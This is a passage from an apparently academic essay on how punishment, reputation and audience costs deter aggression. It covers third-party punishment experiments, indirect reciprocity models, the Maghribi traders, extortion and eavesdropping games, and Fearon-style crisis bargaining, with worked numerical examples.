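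Punishment can deter aggression even when people punish to impress onlookers. A bully at the market should therefore worry more about five traders who can see one another than about five who each see him when no other trader is around. However, the samples were small, and over a third of people punished even when nobody could find out.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that the design of the usual game encourages punishment. The third player decides only whether to punish and how much, so careless answers can only raise the measured amount of punishment. The strategy method presents a series of increasingly unfair gifts, which may lead people to think that the experimenter wants increasingly severe responses. People also have to predict how they will feel, and they often overestimate how upset they would be.

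Pedersen and colleagues tried to remove these problems. Students at the University of Miami saw another player, who was really a computer program, take either $4 or nothing from $5 that belonged to the student or to a stranger. In the next round, the student could give that player money, do nothing, or pay a quarter of any amount they wanted to take away from that player. The students believed that no other player would see their choice.

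Of the 65 people who saw a stranger lose $4, 11 paid to punish the offender, but only two removed at least $4, the amount needed to cancel the offender's gain. Thirteen of the 61 victims removed at least that much. Witnesses reported no more anger than people who saw a player take nothing, once the analysis controlled for envy. Envy would be a poor basis for deterrence, because people can envy an honest trader who does well and may not envy an attacker who gains nothing visible.

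This experiment comes closer to aggression than the dictator game, since the offender took money that another player already had. Bystanders punished very little. But Pedersen and colleagues changed several features of the usual design at once and did not set out to measure the effect of each. *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018) reports that a later series of experiments led to similar doubts.

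Other research partly answers these objections. Kamei and colleagues cite work in which third parties punished similarly with and without the strategy method, so the method may not be to blame. Pedersen and colleagues themselves mention an experiment by Almenberg and others in which third parties could reward dictators as well as punish them, and a small amount of punishment remained when the dictator gave nothing. But Kurzban and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only 15% punished unfair players, which was not significantly different from the share who punished fair ones, and another in which 10% punished members of a different group.

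Two thirds is therefore probably too high for an ordinary encounter between strangers. Researchers still disagree about whether people who punish do so out of self-interest or concern for justice, according to *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026). The motive matters for predicting when people will punish, but it doesn't change how much a punished aggressor loses.

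### Bystanders outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity* (2012) that individuals rarely make sacrifices to punish strangers in everyday life. He interpreted the ethnographic evidence as showing that small societies rely more on gossip, ridicule and collective decisions that require little of any one person.

Punishment can be rare even when the threat of it is strong, because people seldom need to carry out a threat that works. Lergetporer and colleagues suggest that people outside the laboratory may instead overestimate the risk of punishment, as the children did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what bystanders do after someone breaks a rule.

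In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach staged littering in front of strangers. Some bystanders confronted the offender, and some punished indirectly by withholding help that the offender later needed. Bystanders were less likely to confront the offender when they could withhold help. Third-party punishment therefore does happen outside the laboratory, but littering harms nobody in particular, and a litterer is much less frightening than someone who has just attacked another person.

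The best evidence on actual aggression comes from security cameras. Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I be helped?* (2020), examined recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine in ten conflicts, and a victim was more likely to receive help when more people were present. This contradicts the prediction of the volunteer's dilemma, as did the results of Goeree and colleagues.

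Philpot and colleagues counted bystander actions such as calming people down, blocking an attacker's path and pulling people apart, which are not necessarily punishment. In the deterrence condition, these actions mainly reduce g, the gain from attacking, because they make the attack less likely to succeed. They may add little to the attacker's later losses. The cameras recorded only conflicts that had already begun, so they can't show how many people held back because others were there.

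A high rate of intervention in street fights is compatible with a low rate of punishment in Pedersen and colleagues' experiment, because a bystander at a fight can still prevent an injury. Participants in the experiment saw a completed theft of $4, and they could make the thief poorer but could not return the money to the victim.

### Punishing the wrong person and hitting back

People who can punish sometimes punish those who have cooperated, which economists call antisocial punishment. In Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison of victims and bystanders, 15% of third parties punished a cooperator. In Newcastle, when third parties could punish one another, 28% of cooperators were punished even though their partners had also cooperated.

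*Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared 16 cities using a public goods game in which group members could pay to punish one another after seeing who had contributed. This is peer punishment, and it is not direct evidence about bystanders, because anyone who punishes a free-rider has also lost by the free-riding. In some cities, people punished almost only low contributors. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some places this stopped punishment from raising cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Someone who knows only that people in such a place punish harshly would overestimate how well they deter offenders.

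Offenders may also retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *公共財ゲームにおけるピア・ツー・ピアの罰則と反撃の動機* (on the motives for punishment and retaliation in public goods games), found that peer punishment had only limited success when the people punished could punish in return. This was true both for individuals and for teams of three who decided together. The teams' discussions suggested that members punished out of anger at low contributions and retaliated out of anger at being punished.

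After a first round of punishment, people may retaliate against those who punished them or punish others for failing to punish. Kamei, Sharma and Walker note that cooperation suffers in peer-punishment experiments when only those who were punished can respond. It improves when everyone in the group can respond to everyone else, since uninvolved members can then discipline people who punish unfairly or let offenders off.

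The offender could not retaliate against the bystander in any of the third-party experiments described here. People would probably punish an aggressor less often than these results suggest, because an aggressor has just shown a willingness to hurt someone.

Outside the laboratory, people can choose safer ways to punish. Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021) list verbal and physical confrontation, social exclusion and taking away resources as forms of punishment. They note that a punisher may lose support or wellbeing, but may lose almost nothing if the punishment is anonymous. Molho and colleagues, in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), asked 257 people to report the offences they encountered and how they responded. People were more likely to confront an offender when they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip when they had less power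 or when the offence was serious.

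## How reputation restrains aggression, and how it can reward it

Gossip and avoidance can deter an aggressor who must keep dealing with the people who hear about him. Whether they do depends on how many of his future partners learn what he did, how much he needs them, and how patient he is.

Imagine that the market trader needs a different partner in each later period, sharing a van with one and borrowing change from another. A partner who knows about the attack refuses, which leaves him worse off by v. If each partner knows his record with probability q, he loses qv per period on average, starting in the period after the attack. With a discount factor of δ, those losses add up to qv(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), and the attack is not worth making if

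g < q·v·δ/(1 − δ).

If the trader gains 10 from attacking, loses 2 per refusal and has a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side of this reputation condition is 18q, so q must be at least 0.56 to deter him. At a discount factor of 0.8 it is 8q, and he attacks even if every future partner will know. Retaliation by the neighbour makes the condition easier to meet. If the trader expects to lose 4 from retaliation, his net gain is 6, and at a discount factor of 0.9 he is deterred if a third of his partners will hear of the attack.

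The deterrent is weaker when news of an attack spreads slowly. If partners start refusing five periods later than they otherwise would, the attacker's loss falls to 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) of its original size, and q has to be at least 0.94 to deter him. With a delay of six periods, he gains more than he loses even if everybody eventually hears about the attack. Forgiveness has a similar effect. An attacker whom everyone shuns for seven periods loses 9.4, which is less than he gained. If they shun him for eight, he loses 10.3, which is more. Someone who can change his name and start afresh after seven periods also loses only 9.4.

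The condition assumes that future partners will hear of the attack and that those who do will refuse to deal with the attacker.

### Deterrence when nobody knows anyone's record

Cooperation can survive with little information. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied communities in which people keep changing partners, and gave an example in which they sustain cooperation even though each person knows only what has happened to them.

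Suppose players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates until someone cheats him, and from then on cheats everyone he meets. The victim does not have to recognise the offender or tell anyone what happened, because he spreads the cheating by cheating his later partners. If the players are 100 traders and cheating means raiding, the first raid produces two raiders, the offender and his victim. The number of raiders can at most double each round, so raiding takes at least six more rounds to spread to everyone. A trader tempted to make the first raid has to weigh his gain against the collapse of a peace that he also profits from.

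This kind of contagion is fragile. A single mistake sets it off just as a real offence does, and in the basic version nothing stops it. The offender ends up no worse off than people who did nothing wrong. In a large community, he also has plenty of time to profit. With 100 members, for example, 98 of his 99 possible partners are still peaceful in the next round.

Another weakness is that someone who has just been raided may prefer to put up with it and go on cooperating, because raiding others would hasten the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's example therefore works only if cooperating with a raider is painful enough that victims would rather start raiding too.

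Glenn Ellison removed some of these weaknesses in 1994. As Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains, he first assumed a random signal that everyone can see, which lets all players stop retaliating at the same moment. He showed that this makes cooperation feasible no matter how much a player gains by cheating or loses by being cheated. He then showed that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without the signal, and that his equilibria are robust to occasional mistakes.

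In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate contagion with large groups, where information about past behaviour is limited. Members of small groups can see what each person does, so they can exclude or punish the offender directly. Where exclusion is possible, it restrains violence better than contagion, because contagion would lead each victim of an attack to attack somebody else.

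Kandori's second result shows that a large community can do better if each person carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. Sufficiently patient people can then sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Much of the later research is about how to update the label.

### Keeping score

Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for helping those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled it by giving each player a public score. In each interaction, one player can give up c to give another a larger benefit, b. Helping raises that player's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. A player's strategy is the lowest score a recipient can have and still get help.

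In one simulation, 100 players began with randomly chosen strategies and averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation. Strategies that earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player was helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. The same two players almost never met twice, so direct retaliation could not have produced this result.

A simpler version has only two reputations, good for those who helped at their last opportunity and bad for those who refused. Players who help only the good can resist invasion by players who never help only if

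q > c/b,

where q is again the probability of knowing a partner's record. This resembles the reputation condition, with c as the gain from refusing and b as what the refuser loses when a later partner knows. The players also need enough future encounters. When b is ten times c, they need more than about 1.2 rounds per generation if they know everyone's record, 3 if they know a fifth of the records, and 21 if they know 11%.

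Larger groups made cooperation harder to sustain, but for a different reason than in the volunteer's dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, regardless of population size. With the same number of interactions per player, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population with 20 players, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100. Ten witnesses are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so q falls as the group grows unless witnesses pass on what they saw.

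Cooperation also rose and fell in endless cycles when the simulation included mutation. Once nearly everyone was cooperating, players who helped indiscriminately did as well as those who checked scores, and their numbers drifted upwards by chance. Players who never helped could then spread until discriminating players overcame them again. Similarly, traders in a market that has had no bullies for years may stop checking who they deal with, which would make it easier for a bully to succeed there.

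These models are about refusing to help others. A community can record attacks in the same way, but people may be more afraid to refuse to help an attacker than a miser.

### Telling a justified refusal from an offence

Image scoring gives the traders little reason to shun the bully. As Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged, a player who refuses to help low scorers lowers his own score. A trader who turns the bully away therefore loses a point, just as if he had turned away an honest neighbour. With b at ten times c, he saves 1 now and may lose 10 when he next needs help.

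Mistakes make this worse. If a good trader fails to help because his van breaks down, the next person refuses to help him, a third person refuses to help her because she refused him, and so on. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd showed that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable if players sometimes fail to do what they intended.

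The remedy is to judge an act partly by its target. Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in 1986, based on what he called standing. A person loses good standing by refusing to help someone who has it, but not by refusing to help someone who has lost it.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, systematically searched all 4,096 combinations of 16 ways of behaving and 256 ways of assigning reputations, and found eight that maintain a high level of cooperation. These eight rules assign the same reputation in most cases, as the table shows. Where the table lists "either", some of the eight assign a good reputation and others a bad one.

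| Actor's reputation | Partner's reputation | If the actor helps | If the actor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Either | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Either | Either |

A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good, so shunning an aggressor doesn't damage the shunner's reputation. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one, so a single mistake doesn't ruin a reputation permanently. In four of the eight rules, a good person who helps a bad one becomes bad.

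These rules do much to solve second-order free-riding. A trader who refuses to help the bully saves himself effort and keeps his good reputation, so he has no reason to leave the refusing to others. Costly punishment adds little to a system that already works this way, and Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, found it efficient only under limited conditions.

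The leading eight norms achieve full cooperation when errors are rare enough, as *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) explains. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since worked out all the evolutionarily stable norms for communities in which actions or judgements can go wrong. Their analysis reproduces the leading eight but, like the original search, assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each person.

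### When observers disagree

People form different opinions when they see different things or misjudge what they see. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) modelled a population whose members form their own judgements and sometimes get them wrong. Most of the leading eight strategies were no longer stable under these conditions. Even when one of them did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

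One disagreement about someone's reputation leads to others. Anna wrongly believes that Ben robbed someone, and refuses to deal with him. Carl knows that Ben is honest, so he thinks worse of Anna for refusing him. When Carl then refuses to deal with Anna, people who still think well of her think worse of him. All three have followed the same rule, and none of them has robbed anybody. A rule that makes judgements depend on reputations is more vulnerable to this than image scoring, because a wrong opinion of one person distorts the assessment of everyone who deals with him.

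Like mistaken punishment, this weakens deterrence even if most people hear about real attacks. If 80% of partners would shun an aggressor after an attack but 30% would shun him even without one, he loses the cooperation of only half of his partners by attacking. In the original example, he would lose 9 and gain 10.

One remedy is for observers to share what they know. In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe reports numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. But observers can also agree on something false. If Anna persuades the whole market that Ben is a thief, the observers stop quarreling, but Ben loses everyone's cooperation for something he didn't do.

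Judging people by degrees can also limit the damage from mistaken observations. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels good and bad with a numerical scale. A mistaken observation then changes a respected person's score slightly instead of making them an outcast. But a real first offence may also change the score only slightly, which would weaken deterrence.

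### Merchants who shared information

The best-known historical case of community enforcement is that of the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century through agents in distant ports. An agent in Sicily could embezzle the goods of a merchant in Egypt, who would struggle to prove it or recover anything. Many of the merchants' letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept them.

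The economic historian Avner Greif argued from these letters that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news about agents' conduct, and all refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation. In one of Greif's examples, from about 1055, Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him.

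The reputation condition shows why a coalition would have been useful. An agent who can steal 10 and has a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest if losing his position would cost him at least 1.1 per period. A merchant can arrange this by paying him 1.1 more than he could earn elsewhere. But if half of the other merchants would hire him even after he stole, the premium has to be 2.2. Sharing information therefore lowered the pay needed to keep agents honest.

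Greif also explained why a merchant with no interest in justice would join the boycott. A known cheat is unlikely to be hired by anyone else, so he has less to lose by cheating again and must be paid a larger premium to stay honest. A merchant who expects others to shun the cheat therefore does better to hire someone with a clean record. If merchants expected others to hire the cheat, they would have little reason to avoid him.

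Acemoglu and Wolitzky still cite the Maghribi traders as a prominent example, but historians disagree about the evidence. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that none of Greif's cases shows that a coalition existed. They argued that the traders used both courts and reputation to enforce agreements with their agents, as other European merchants did. Greif replied that many of the court cases they relied on were unrelated to long-distance trade, and that the law played only a marginal part in controlling agents overseas.

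Both sides accept that a bad reputation harmed a merchant. They disagree about whether the whole community acted together and whether it could have managed without courts. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that reputation helped restrain cheating, but weak evidence that a boycott was enough by itself. It also concerns agents who wanted future employment from the people they might cheat, which gave them a reason for restraint that a raider who wants only a community's goods does not have.

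The Maghribi merchants knew one another or had friends in common. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) asked how reputation could work among strangers at the fairs of Champagne, where traders from all over Europe met and might never meet again. They proposed that it worked through a private judge, the law merchant, who kept a record of people who had not paid damages.

In their model, a trader can pay the judge a fee before a deal to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgement against him. If the other party then cheats, the trader can complain only if he made this check. The judge awards damages but has no power to collect them. A cheat who doesn't pay goes on the record, and future partners who check it will not trade honestly with him.

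Because traders can complain only if they have made the enquiry, each has a selfish reason to keep the system going. Otherwise everyone would prefer others to pay for the record. The damages also have to fall within a certain range. If a trader can gain 10 by cheating and his future at the fair is worth 18 to him, damages below 10 won't deter him, and he will leave rather than pay damages above 18.

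The judge could himself extort honest traders by threatening to falsely report an unpaid judgement against any who refuse him a bribe. Milgrom, North and Weingast showed that he can have reason to stay honest if the fees he would lose once traders stopped trusting him are worth more to him than the bribes.

The historical accuracy of this account is also disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded in another article in 2012 that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. The model still shows that a central record could replace personal acquaintance, but it is weaker evidence that one ever did so without government backing.

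### Fighting to frighten later opponents

A record of aggression can be a handicap, but it can also be an asset, because people who learn that someone is dangerous may give him what he wants.

Backward induction implies that the store in the chain-store paradox cannot deter later rivals by fighting earlier ones. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this reasoning fails if rivals think there is even a small chance that the store prefers fighting.

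These models describe a store defending its markets, but the same mathematics also describes extortion. An extortionist visits 20 neighbours one after another and demands 5 from each. A neighbour who refuses loses nothing if the extortionist backs down, but if the extortionist fights, the neighbour loses 10 and the extortionist loses 4. If the neighbours are sure that the extortionist would lose by fighting, the last one refuses, and so does everyone before him.

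Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the extortionist is a man who fights whoever refuses him. An ordinary extortionist can exploit his neighbours' doubt by fighting too. If he backs down even once, the remaining neighbours know he is ordinary, and none of them pays. If he fights an early refusal, he loses 4 but leaves the others unsure, so he can go on collecting 5 from each of them.

A neighbour pays if he thinks the chance of a fight is above one half. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, he pays if the probability that the extortionist is a true fighter is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of neighbours left, including him. Since 0.1 is more than (1/2)⁴ but less than (1/2)³, everyone pays until only three neighbours are left.

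| Initial chance that he is a true fighter | Neighbours who pay before anyone tests him |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.1% | 11 of 20 |
| 1% | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 17 of 20 |

At 10%, the extortionist collects 85 without fighting. A place may therefore be peaceful because everyone there is paying. Early resistance would not reveal whether he is an ordinary extortionist or a true fighter, because both would respond to it in the same way.

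A longer future makes this aggressor more willing to fight, whereas in the reputation condition he holds back to protect his future. Each additional neighbour waiting to see what happens increases what he can gain from an early show of force.

A reputation for toughness is just as useful to a potential victim. A neighbour who expects many visits from extortionists has the same reason to fight the first one at a loss. Whether such reputations increase or reduce aggression overall depends on whether aggressors or targets are better placed to build them. An extortionist who visits 20 people has the advantage, because he has more future demands to protect than any one of them has future visits from him to fear.

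### When bystanders remember who won

Animals watch each other's fights, and a watcher may later treat the winner differently from the loser. Biologists call this eavesdropping. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, concluded that it increases violence, although one might expect it to reduce violence by helping animals avoid dangerous opponents.

Johnstone started from the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. If two doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, and neither is hurt. If two hawks meet, they fight, and one takes the prize while the other is injured. Johnstone added eavesdroppers, which act as doves towards an opponent that won its last contest and as hawks towards one that lost.

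Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, restate the model with formulas for how common each type becomes. If the prize is worth 1 and an injury is worth −4, a population without eavesdroppers settles at 25% hawks and 75% doves. When eavesdropping is possible, it settles at 25% hawks, 25% doves and 50% eavesdroppers. The table shows what follows from those proportions.

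| | Without eavesdropping | With eavesdropping |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an animal acts as a hawk | 25% | 50% |
| Contests in which both act as hawks | 6% | 17% |
| Average gain per contest | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Aggression doubles because winning now also brings a reward in the next contest. Against an eavesdropper, a hawk that won its last contest gets the prize without a fight and gains 1, while a hawk that lost has to fight and loses 1.5 on average, a difference of 2.5. Half of a hawk's opponents are eavesdroppers, so a victory is worth an extra 1.25 in the next contest, which is more than the original prize. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* quotes Johnstone, who describes this advantage as effectively adding to the value of whatever the animals are fighting over.

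Eavesdroppers avoid some fights. If animals acted as hawks half the time regardless of their opponent, both opponents would do so in 25% of contests, but the actual figure is 17%. The increase in aggression outweighs this benefit. Eavesdropping also makes it dangerous to be seen losing, because the next eavesdropper will attack the loser.

In this model, accurate information makes aggression advantageous. Baker and colleagues studied a version in which each animal's genes set its chances of becoming a hawk, a dove or an eavesdropper. They found that fighting fell back towards its original level as eavesdroppers made more mistakes about who had won. In the models of indirect reciprocity, by contrast, mistakes tended to undermine good behaviour.

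In Johnstone's model, all animals are equally strong and chance decides their fights, so a past victory does not predict how well an animal will fight next time. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, assumed instead that strength varies and that the stronger animal always wins. Their animals live in groups of three, and each knows its own strength but not that of the others. An animal that watches another win gains evidence of the winner's strength, and a weak observer does better to give way.

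In one model, eavesdropping reduces fighting. In a version where a fight harms each side by as much as the prize is worth, however unequal their strength, a third of animals are strong enough to be willing to fight an unknown opponent. Only about 7% are willing to challenge one they have seen win, even if they have won a fight themselves.

This result contradicts Johnstone's less than it seems to. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt considered only animals that were already strong enough to fight without any information, and assumed that eavesdropping could not make weaker ones start. Their model could therefore show aggression falling or staying the same, but never rising. It shows that observers can avoid hopeless fights when victories reveal strength, but it doesn't test whether weaker animals would start fighting to gain a reputation, which is the effect Johnstone found.

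Experiments on fish support the assumption the two models share. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite experiments in which male Siamese fighting fish were more willing to fight males they had seen lose than males they had seen win. Green swordtails that had watched a fight were less likely to start or escalate one with the winner. But these experiments measured the observers' behavior and did not test whether the fighters had become more aggressive because they could gain a reputation. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt also mention a model by Richard McElreath in which reputation reduces fighting, so the theoretical results remain mixed.

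### Whether observers avoid, punish or submit

A reputation for aggression is a burden when the people who learn of it withdraw or punish, and an advantage when they give in. Real communities usually contain both kinds of people. If a share s of informed partners submit to the aggressor, each giving him w, and the rest avoid him, each leaving him worse off by v, the reputation condition becomes

g < q·[(1 − s)v − s·w]·δ/(1 − δ).

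With v and w both at 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a partner who always knows the record, the right-hand side is 18(1 − 2s). If nobody submits, it is 18. If a quarter submit, it falls to 9, so an attack that gains 10 is worth making even though the reputation still harms the attacker. If more than half submit, the reputation benefits him. At three quarters, it adds 9 to the 10 he gains from the attack. If observers punish him instead of only staying away, v rises, and a larger share must submit before his reputation benefits him.

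News of an attack deters aggressors if most people who hear it avoid them, but helps aggressors if most people submit. Either effect grows as people become more likely to hear the news. An extortionist whose targets tend to submit will therefore want everyone to know what he did to the last person who refused. Someone who wants to discourage attacks by publicising them should first find out how the audience is likely to react.

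The models differ largely because they give observers different choices. A person who can walk away has little reason to submit, however frightening the aggressor is. Greif's merchants could easily avoid a cheat by hiring another agent. The neighbours in the extortion example can only pay or risk a fight, and an animal in the hawk-dove game cannot look for another prize elsewhere.

Observers who cannot leave may still be able to join forces. The extortionist's neighbours give in because each faces him alone. If they all fought back whenever he attacked one of them, he might lose more in a fight than he could hope to collect afterwards. But joint defence would bring back the problem of second-order free-riding.

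A reputation for aggression can make people less willing to cooperate with someone but more willing to give way to him. If a market trader threatens his neighbour, the other traders might stop lending him change but still move their stalls when he asks for the space. Whether the threat was a mistake depends on whether he needs their help more often than he wants their space.

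## How audience costs bind a party that has made a threat

A threat also changes the incentives of whoever makes it, because the people who heard it may punish a retreat. Suppose a leader threatens to seize a disputed island unless the state holding it gives it up. The island is worth 10 to her, she has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost her 8. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 to her. If the other state refuses, she would back down, because that gets her 0, so the threat is a bluff.

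Now suppose that her voters would punish her for backing down, with an audience cost of 4. Retreat is then worth −4 to her and war is still worth −3, so she would fight, and her threat is credible. If the voters also impose a belligerence cost of 2 for fighting, war is worth −5 and she again prefers to retreat.

The last column of the table shows how likely the other state must be to give in before the threat is worth making.

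| Penalties | Retreat | War | If the other state refuses | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | She retreats | Above 0 |
| Audience cost of 2 | −2 | −3 | She retreats | 17% |
| Audience cost of 4 | −4 | −3 | She fights | 23% |
| Audience cost of 4, belligerence cost of 2 for fighting | −4 | −5 | She retreats | 29% |
| Audience cost of 4, belligerence cost of 2 for threatening | −6 | −5 | She fights | 38% |

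Audience costs make bluffing less attractive. Without them, a party loses nothing by backing down from a failed bluff, so even a small chance of success makes bluffing worthwhile. Raising the audience cost above 3 does not discourage bluffing any further, because the party would then rather fight than back down.

If the audience cost is above 3, her threat is credible, and the state she threatens has more reason to give in if it knows this. But it may still refuse, because it has misjudged her or has taken a public stand of its own. She is then locked into a war that leaves her with −3, when she could have had 0 by saying nothing.

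A belligerence cost frees a leader from having to carry out her threat only if voters impose it for fighting. If they impose it for making the threat, she bears it equally whether she fights or backs down, so she still fights when her demand is refused. This cost instead discourages her from making the threat.

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) estimated how much approval American presidents lose in different ways. They argued that audience costs can be large enough to lock a president into a threat, making him prefer to fight even a war he will not win.

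### How a crisis unfolds in Fearon's model

In the example, the audience cost is fixed and only one side has an audience. Fearon instead modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up while giving up becomes more painful. At every moment, each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate, which here means holding out a little longer. If either attacks, they fight a war that leaves both worse off. If one backs down, the other gets the prize, and the one who backed down incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the crisis began. Each leader knows how much she would lose by fighting but not how much the other would.

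In *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, Özyurt (2014) restates the game with audience costs that grow at a constant rate, which makes it possible to work through an example. Suppose the prize is worth 6 to each leader, and each would lose between 0 and 9 in a war, with every value equally likely. Leader A's audience cost grows by 2 a week and leader B's by 1.

In equilibrium, neither leader backs down after the third week. By then, A would lose 6 by backing down and B would lose 3. A therefore never backs down if she would lose less than 6 by fighting, which has a probability of two thirds. B never backs down if she would lose less than 3 by fighting, which has a probability of one third. Leaders who would lose more than that by fighting back down before the end of the third week, and they choose the moment at random so that the opponent cannot profit by predicting it. B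 backs down immediately a third of the time.

Each leader learns about the other by seeing that she has not yet given up.

| Time | A's cost of backing down | B's cost of backing down | Chance that A will never back down | Chance that B will never back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Just after it starts | 0 | 0 | 67% | 50% |
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 78% | 67% |
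| Week 2 | 4 | 2 | 89% | 83% |
| Week 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Overall, B backs down 62% of the time and A 16%, and they go to war in the remaining 22%. The two leaders differ only in how fast their audience costs grow, so the example illustrates Fearon's main result that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He expected democracies to have stronger audiences than authoritarian states, and so to signal their intentions more clearly. Crises between democracies should also escalate in fewer steps, because audience costs that grow quickly soon separate the leaders who will fight from those who won't.

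He also found that publicly known differences in military strength, or in how much each side wants the prize, do not directly affect who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both leaders have already considered them in deciding whether to enter it.

Leaders sometimes learn too late to prevent a war that neither will retreat. If A would lose 5 by fighting and B would lose 2, each would have been better off giving up on the first day. By the end of the third week they know that neither will retreat, and they fight because retreating has become worse than fighting. Such wars are more likely in the model because the leaders cannot split the prize. The model also assumes that audiences always punish retreat, and that each leader knows how quickly the other's audience cost is growing.

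### When a stronger audience is a handicap

In Fearon's model, a leader always benefits from an audience cost that grows faster. Özyurt showed that this depends on why some leaders refuse to retreat. Fearon's leaders hold out only if war would be less painful than the audience cost, so a higher audience cost makes a leader more likely to stand firm. Özyurt assumed instead that some leaders never back down, however bad a war would be, perhaps because they are sure that domestic politicians would reject any concession. The other leaders are flexible but can imitate the stubborn ones.

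Let v be the value of the prize, w the loss from war, and z the chance that a leader is stubborn. If the leaders differ only in their audiences, the one whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage only when

v/w > z/(1 − z).

Suppose the prize is worth 2, half of all leaders are stubborn, and audience costs again grow by 2 a week for A and 1 for B. If each would lose 1 in a war, v/w is 2, and B gives up immediately a quarter of the time. If each would lose 8, v/w is 0.25, and A gives up immediately a quarter of the time instead.

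A loses more by holding out than B does, so she will do it only if B is fairly likely to give up soon. In equilibrium, a flexible B therefore gives up at a faster rate than a flexible A, so if B is still holding out after a few days, A has strong evidence that B is stubborn. If war would not be too painful, A starts to prefer it before she is convinced that B is stubborn, and B has to worry about that. If war would be a disaster, she is convinced before she starts to prefer war.

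A penalty that starts larger but grows no faster always helps in this model. Özyurt suggests that the handicap could explain why leaders often keep their threats vague, as American presidents did over Bosnia in the 1990s. The handicap probably matters most when the prize is small or war would be ruinous. With a prize of 10 and a war loss of 3, as in the first example, more than 77% of leaders would have to be stubborn before a stronger audience became a disadvantage.

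### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also show that she is serious by spending resources before anyone challenges her. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this sinking costs and contrasted it with tying hands, or creating an audience cost that she incurs only if she fails to follow through. Mobilizing troops is his example of a sunk cost.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for a state defending something it already holds. Suppose the leader now holds the island. A hesitant leader values it at 10, so war is worth −3 to her and she would give up the island if attacked. A determined leader values it at 20, so war is worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2 and she would fight. Half of leaders are determined, and a challenger cannot tell which kind it faces. Three quarters of challengers would stay away if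 they were sure the leader would fight, but only a quarter would stay away if they thought the chance of a fight was one half.

A determined leader who sinks costs has to spend 7.5, because a hesitant leader would gain by imitating anything less. If challengers thought the hesitant leader was determined, she would keep the island three quarters of the time, which is worth 7.5 to her. If the leader ties her hands instead, a penalty of just over 3 for backing down is enough to make even a hesitant leader fight.

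The table gives the results of applying the model to these numbers.

| Method | Determined leader gets | Hesitant leader gets | Average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 37.5% |
| Sinking costs | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 12.5% |
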